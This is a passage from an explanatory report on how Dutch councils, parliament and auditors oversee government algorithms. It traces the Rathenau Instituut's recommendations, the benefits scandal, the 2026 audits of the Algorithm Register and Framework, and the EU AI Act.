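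There is less evidence that councils themselves now exercise more control. Much of the recent scrutiny comes from local audit offices, which investigate municipal policy and report to the council. In early 2025, Utrecht's audit office asked the parties on the council what its study of algorithms should examine. They mentioned transparency, discrimination and exclusion in particular, according to Rekenkamer Utrecht's *Onderzoeksplan algoritmes* (2025). These concerns are broader than the focus on privacy in 2020, but the parties raised them in response to the audit office's question.

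Rekenkamer Utrecht's *Verantwoord omgaan met algoritmes* (2025) found that the city had set no specific goals for its algorithms and no indicators to measure whether they achieved anything. The council received only general information and had little insight into how the city used algorithms. Councillors wanted more specific and up-to-date information, and the audit office recommended that the city agree with the council on providing it. A digitalisation paragraph in council proposals could have met part of that need, though it would not have covered algorithms already in use.

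Other audit offices have taken up the subject. The one in Deventer sent its council a quick scan in November 2025, according to Gemeente Deventer's *Bestuurlijke reactie rekenkamerrapport AI* (2025). Rekenkamer Enschede's *Siri, ChatGPT en hun collega's* begins by explaining what algorithms are, on the grounds that councillors are not experts and find them hard to understand. Das and colleagues had argued that councillors do not need specific technical knowledge to debate the social effects of algorithms. That is true of many questions, but a councillor who does not know what a risk score is will struggle to judge an alderman's answer about it.

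Councillors have since started using AI in their own work. The radio station BNR surveyed councillors, aldermen, clerks and municipal secretaries, and three quarters of the councillors who responded used chatbots, according to Gemeente.nu's *Gebruik AI in gemeentepolitiek verhoogt werkdruk ambtenaren* (2026). The sample was too small to be representative, and using a chatbot differs from supervising the municipality's algorithms. Respondents said that councillors who used to ask one or two questions now sometimes submitted ten detailed ones, often with mistakes, and that some knew too little about the subject when colleagues pressed them. Officials answer these questions partly with AI. Lieke Hendrix, Breda's municipal secretary, said that AI handles factual questions reasonably well but falls short when an answer needs a political message.

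## What did it recommend on transparency and accountability, and has government followed?

A council cannot judge an algorithm if only the people who run it know how it works. In *Valuable digitalisation*, van Est and colleagues based their account of harmful algorithms on *Weapons of Math Destruction* (2016) by the American mathematician Cathy O'Neil. She considers algorithms a danger to society if they are opaque, used on a massive scale and socially damaging. The researchers proposed a rule for each danger: make algorithms transparent, start small to leave time to remove harmful effects, and keep tracking the social effects as use grows.

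One of their examples shows how a prediction can help cause the outcome it predicts. A model predicts that people with a criminal record will reoffend, so employers turn them down. Without work, a former offender is more likely to commit another crime, which then appears to confirm the model. An official who only checked whether the predictions came true would conclude that the model worked well. To find the damage, someone would have to compare the rejected applicants with similar people who did get a job.

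### Debate, policy and technical safeguards

Van Est and colleagues describe three strategies for protecting public values. The most basic is democratic debate, in which aldermen explain a project's purpose, defend it and account for how they deal with the ethical problems. In theory, this debate shapes municipal projects, but Das and colleagues found two years later that councils hardly ever discussed digital technology.

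Municipalities can also pass bylaws, fund projects that take ethical questions seriously, and use their purchasing terms to secure access to data. Purchasing terms matter most where a supplier runs the system, as with Eindhoven's street lighting. Van Est and colleagues also want municipalities to explain projects frankly to residents, be open about the interests involved, and preferably let residents help with the design.

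The remaining safeguards are technical and organisational. Municipalities can hire specialists such as data protection officers, build privacy into a system from the start (privacy by design) and use software that records the options and limits for collecting, analysing and using data. They can also study a system's effects through structured impact assessments, which European data protection law already required for privacy. Van Est and colleagues expected growing demand for an algorithmic version that would examine the quality of the data, whether anyone can explain the decisions and how effective the algorithm is.

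### Four answers from outside the institute

The institute also asked outsiders how people can stay in charge of algorithms. *Decent Digitisation* (Hamer and Kool, 2018) includes their four answers. Peters wrote in the preface that digitisation should support the values in the Dutch constitution and human rights conventions, but the answers are the outsiders' own views.

Marlies van Eck, who had written a doctoral thesis on automated government decisions, pointed to the step in which someone translates a law into computer instructions. She was allowed to inspect some of the documents but still could not tell how government had interpreted the law. A court normally reviews the reasoning behind a decision, so it has little to review if neither the citizen nor the judge knows the reasons for an automated one.

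Eduard Nazarski, the director of Amnesty International Netherlands, described an American experiment with predictive policing. Kristian Lum and William Isaac ran the software on drug crime records from the police in Oakland, California. It predicted drug crime in the areas where officers had already found a lot of it. When the researchers added public health data on drug use, the software also pointed to many other parts of the city. Nazarski saw no easy solution, because police records are incomplete and linking more databases to fill the gaps intrudes on privacy. He wanted society to agree on who is responsible when an algorithm is wrong and where victims can get justice.

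Erik Akerboom, the national police commissioner, wrote that it would also be unacceptable for the police not to use technology that can improve safety. He stressed that the Dutch predictive policing system does not replace officers' judgement, and argued that the police need experiments to discover the risks. Experiments can only do that if someone measures the results. Two years later, in *Investeer in digitalisering die werkt voor mensen* (2020), the Rathenau Instituut told parliament that there was no scientific proof that the system made police work more effective.

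Siri Beerends of SETUP, a Dutch media lab, said transparency is only a first step, because people also have to understand what they see. She added that the right to object to the use of one's data often comes too late to prevent harm. Hamer and Kool concluded that even programmers do not always understand systems that weigh a huge number of variables, so someone also has to decide who is responsible for what. This is more robust than relying on transparency alone, because citizens can hold an organisation responsible for a decision that nobody can fully explain.

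### Advice to parliament under Peters

The Rathenau Instituut's *Tekort aan democratische controle over digitalisering* (2019) argued that ethical codes could not replace law, because nobody can enforce a voluntary code and it is unclear whose code applies when organisations work together in chains. It called for legislation, stronger regulators and more democratic control over how government itself collects, analyses and uses data. It also suggested a body or fund to help and compensate people whose data had been misused.

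By June 2020 the institute was also pressing parliament to ask whether digital systems worked. SyRI, the anti-fraud system, had not improved fraud detection, and a court had ruled in February that the law behind it violated the right to respect for private life. The judge also found that the system was not transparent or verifiable enough, according to the European Liberal Forum's *Algorithms and Local Government* (2021). The Rathenau Instituut recommended small experiments that professionals and citizens help shape. It said parliament could ask government to report periodically on whether large digital projects met their goals, and should keep asking who is responsible when things go wrong.

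The Rathenau Instituut's *Grip op algoritmische besluitvorming bij de overheid* went to a Senate working group on AI in March 2021, five months before Peters died. Its most original point is that programmers who turn laws into code can end up making policy without parliament seeing it. Some laws are so precise that programmers can copy the rules almost directly, such as the one that sets how much income creditors must leave a debtor. Other laws require judgement, for instance about which faults are serious enough to withdraw a permit, and the programmer has to make that judgement when writing the code. The institute suggested involving IT professionals when officials draft laws, and requiring assessments or audits that record these choices.

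The study also deals with mistakes that spread. An error in the police's number plate file can lead officers to stop the same driver repeatedly. The National Ombudsman held the police responsible for correcting such an error, even if it came from another agency. The institute wanted citizens to be able to explain their situation to a person with the power to overrule the system. It also noted that European data protection law sets safeguards for fully automated decisions but is unclear about partly automated ones. Many of the Dutch government's algorithmic decisions are partly automated.

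### The childcare benefits scandal

The childcare benefits scandal had just shown how such failures can harm people. The tax authority treated parents as fraudsters, sometimes because of small mistakes, and tens of thousands got into serious financial trouble. A parliamentary committee published its findings in December 2020 as *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice"), and the cabinet resigned the following month. The European Liberal Forum, citing the data protection regulator, notes that the tax authority had also recorded applicants' nationality.

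The Rathenau Instituut used the scandal to argue that officials must be able to intervene quickly when a system goes wrong. The law was also part of the problem, because it did not allow officials to treat parents individually. A clear explanation of the algorithm would have helped a parent contest being singled out, but it would not have made the law less strict.

The Rathenau Instituut's *Algoritmes afwegen* (2022) later examined profiling algorithms at the agencies that carry out government policy. It cites the scandal as an illustration of how hard it is to detect discrimination and explain a system's choices, but it studied other cases. It is therefore not evidence that the institute's recommendations would have prevented the scandal.

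### Advice after Peters' death

The institute's fullest advice to parliament on officials' use of algorithms dates from 8 February 2023, about eighteen months after Peters died. The Rathenau Instituut's *Data-ethiek* (2023) continues work from her time, but she had no part in it. It starts from the view that government can rarely remove every risk of discrimination, hacking or invasion of privacy, so politicians must choose which risks to accept.

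The institute recommended publishing impact assessments, which it had found were often incomplete. A complete one should cover the cost of controls such as checking for bias, the evidence that the system works, and the alternatives, including not using an algorithm. Agencies should also repeat the assessment, because some effects only appear later.

An assessment should also state how the agency measures fairness. One method checks whether a group is over-represented among the people the algorithm selects. Another accounts for differences between groups to equalise their chances of selection. The same system can be fair by one method and unfair by the other, and the institute considered the choice between them political.

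The institute also wanted to strengthen the position of citizens who suspect discrimination. It said government should tell them when an algorithm contributed to a decision, and that parliament could ask the cabinet to look into shifting part of the burden of proof. Parliament could also ask whether the law should protect people from discrimination on more grounds, since algorithms may sort them by sensitive characteristics such as income.

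The last recommendation was to clarify what government has to explain. Suppose an algorithm selects someone for a fraud investigation. The official who investigates can give reasons for the outcome, but those reasons do not explain why the algorithm selected that person. A public register does not explain the selection either, because it describes systems rather than individual decisions.

### Influence and resemblance

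The interior ministry had requested the 2022 study of profiling, and its state secretary thanked the institute for it in *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (2022). According to the Rathenau Instituut, the government's response included two measures that still exist. One is the Algorithm Register, a public website where government bodies describe the algorithms they use. The other became the Algorithm Framework, which collects the requirements and advice for using algorithms responsibly.

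This is good evidence that the study contributed to the policy, but not that the policy would have looked different without it. The lower house had separately asked for human rights assessments to be compulsory and, where possible, published.

The evidence mostly shows that government policy resembles the Senate advice. The Eerste Kamer's *Grip op algoritmische besluitvorming bij de overheid* (2023) contains the state secretary's reply to that study and to a closing note, the Rathenau Instituut's *Algoritmische overheidsbesluitvorming* (September 2022). The state secretary wrote that the options in both fitted well with the direction of government policy, but this doesn't show that the policy came from them.

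The government also held back on some points in its reply. The state secretary supported compulsory impact assessments, but wanted to align them with the coming European AI Act. Ministers had "no exact picture" of how often public bodies carried them out, and had not decided whether to publish the full results or show them only to regulators. The state secretary also saw little value in human intervention for large numbers of simple decisions. That is reasonable if the decisions really are simple, but the benefits scandal began with rules that left little room for judgement.

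The institute did visibly influence the Senate's own agenda. The Senate still keeps its file on the subject under the title of the 2021 study. That file includes the Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties' *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (2025), which returns to a promise that public bodies will carry out, repeat and publish human rights assessments.

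A European Liberal Forum paper, written with the think tank of the Dutch party D66, credits *Urgent Upgrade* for its warning about public values. The paper includes questions about algorithms that local representatives put to their municipalities. So the institute's ideas also reached local politics through a party, though the paper draws on many other sources.

### What the auditors found in 2026

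In October 2026 the government published two studies by its audit service, the Auditdienst Rijk. Gemeente.nu's *Algoritmekader vaak papieren werkelijkheid, ingekochte algoritmes blinde vlek* (2026) reports that the study of the Algorithm Framework covered eight national organisations, including the tax authority and the benefits agency UWV. Six had hardly known the framework before the audit. Staff who develop and manage algorithms found it too complex, and it existed mostly on paper. Only three of the eight could largely show that their algorithm complied with data protection law.

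The other study covered 37 entries in the Algorithm Register from ten national organisations. The administrative details were nearly always in order, but the substance was weaker:

- Two thirds of the entries had nothing in the field for impact assessments.
- The field for weighing pros and cons contained almost nothing but advantages.
- Outsiders could not follow a third of the entries.
- Five of the ten organisations had no process for registering algorithms they had bought, and two called this a blind spot.

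In 2023 the state secretary presented the register as the place where the public could at least see that an assessment had taken place. For most of these entries the public cannot see that, although an assessment may have been done even where the field is empty. The one-sided lists of advantages also fall far short of the open weighing of values that the institute had asked for.

Both studies looked at national bodies, so the figures do not apply to municipalities. But municipalities use the same register and framework and often buy their software, so they may well have the same problem with purchased algorithms. It is not always clear whether the developer or the user should register an algorithm, and the auditors advised the ministry to settle this. They also proposed a decision tree to show organisations which requirements apply to their type of algorithm. One organisation already assigns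 responsibility for each algorithm separately. This takes more work, but it comes close to what Hamer and Kool recommended in 2018.

### Face scans at the municipal counter

Municipalities have quickly adopted at least one sensitive technology, software that compares a person's face with the photo on their identity document. More than half now use it, according to Gemeente.nu's *Meer dan helft gemeenten gebruikt gezichtsscans bij vaststellen identiteit* (2026). In Enschede and Losser, residents who apply for a passport or identity card must undergo the comparison.

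State secretary Van der Burg defended it as a way to prevent identity fraud. A photo can be ten years old, and counter staff are not very good at recognising faces. Van der Burg also said the software should support staff and that algorithms alone should not make the decision. This matches the institute's view of human control, but there is no sign that it came from the institute.

The Dutch Data Protection Authority has raised concerns that no law explicitly permits this use of biometric data, and the cabinet is preparing changes to provide a legal basis. Until then, municipalities are responsible for their own use of the software and must assess the privacy risks beforehand. The ministry does not know which municipalities have the required safeguards.

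Municipalities across the country adopted the scans before anyone had a national picture of the technology's risks. This is the opposite of what van Est and colleagues advised, even though individual municipalities may have introduced the scans carefully.

### Measuring what algorithms do to people

The CPB, the government's economic research institute, supports the advice to keep tracking social effects. In guidance described in Gemeente.nu's *CPB* (2026), it explains that an algorithm can predict well without improving anything for society. In one municipality, a car that scans number plates to check parking found more violations at a lower cost, but it also led to more objections and paperwork for residents, which nobody had taken into account.

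The CPB advises organisations to plan the measurement when they set up the system, collect suitable data and choose a proper comparison group. The measure should fit the purpose. For inspections it could be how often an inspector finds a violation, and for other interventions whether people's situation changes. This addresses the problem in the former offenders example, where accurate predictions can hide the harm. The CPB's advice resembles the 2018 rule, but Gemeente.nu does not mention the institute as a source. In the audit of the framework, only two of the algorithms had measurable indicators that matched their purpose.

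### The European AI Act

The AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, makes some of these safeguards compulsory. Public bodies that use a high-risk AI system, for example to assess who is entitled to benefits, will have to study its effects on fundamental rights before first using it. They will also have to register its use in a European database and assign competent people to oversee it. The Act's bans on a small number of practices have applied since February 2025.

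Most of the law's duties for high-risk systems were originally due to start in August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them for systems such as benefit assessments until December 2027 at the latest, so public bodies have had to prepare for a deadline that could change. The 2024 text also gave them until August 2030 to make older high-risk systems comply.

The Act will not cover everything the institute worried about, because it applies only to AI. A system that only follows rules written by people can fall outside it, even if it decides who gets a benefit or whom an inspector visits. The Algorithm Framework has a similar weakness. According to the Gemeente.nu report on the audits, it concentrates on AI and pays less attention to other algorithms, such as automated risk selection.
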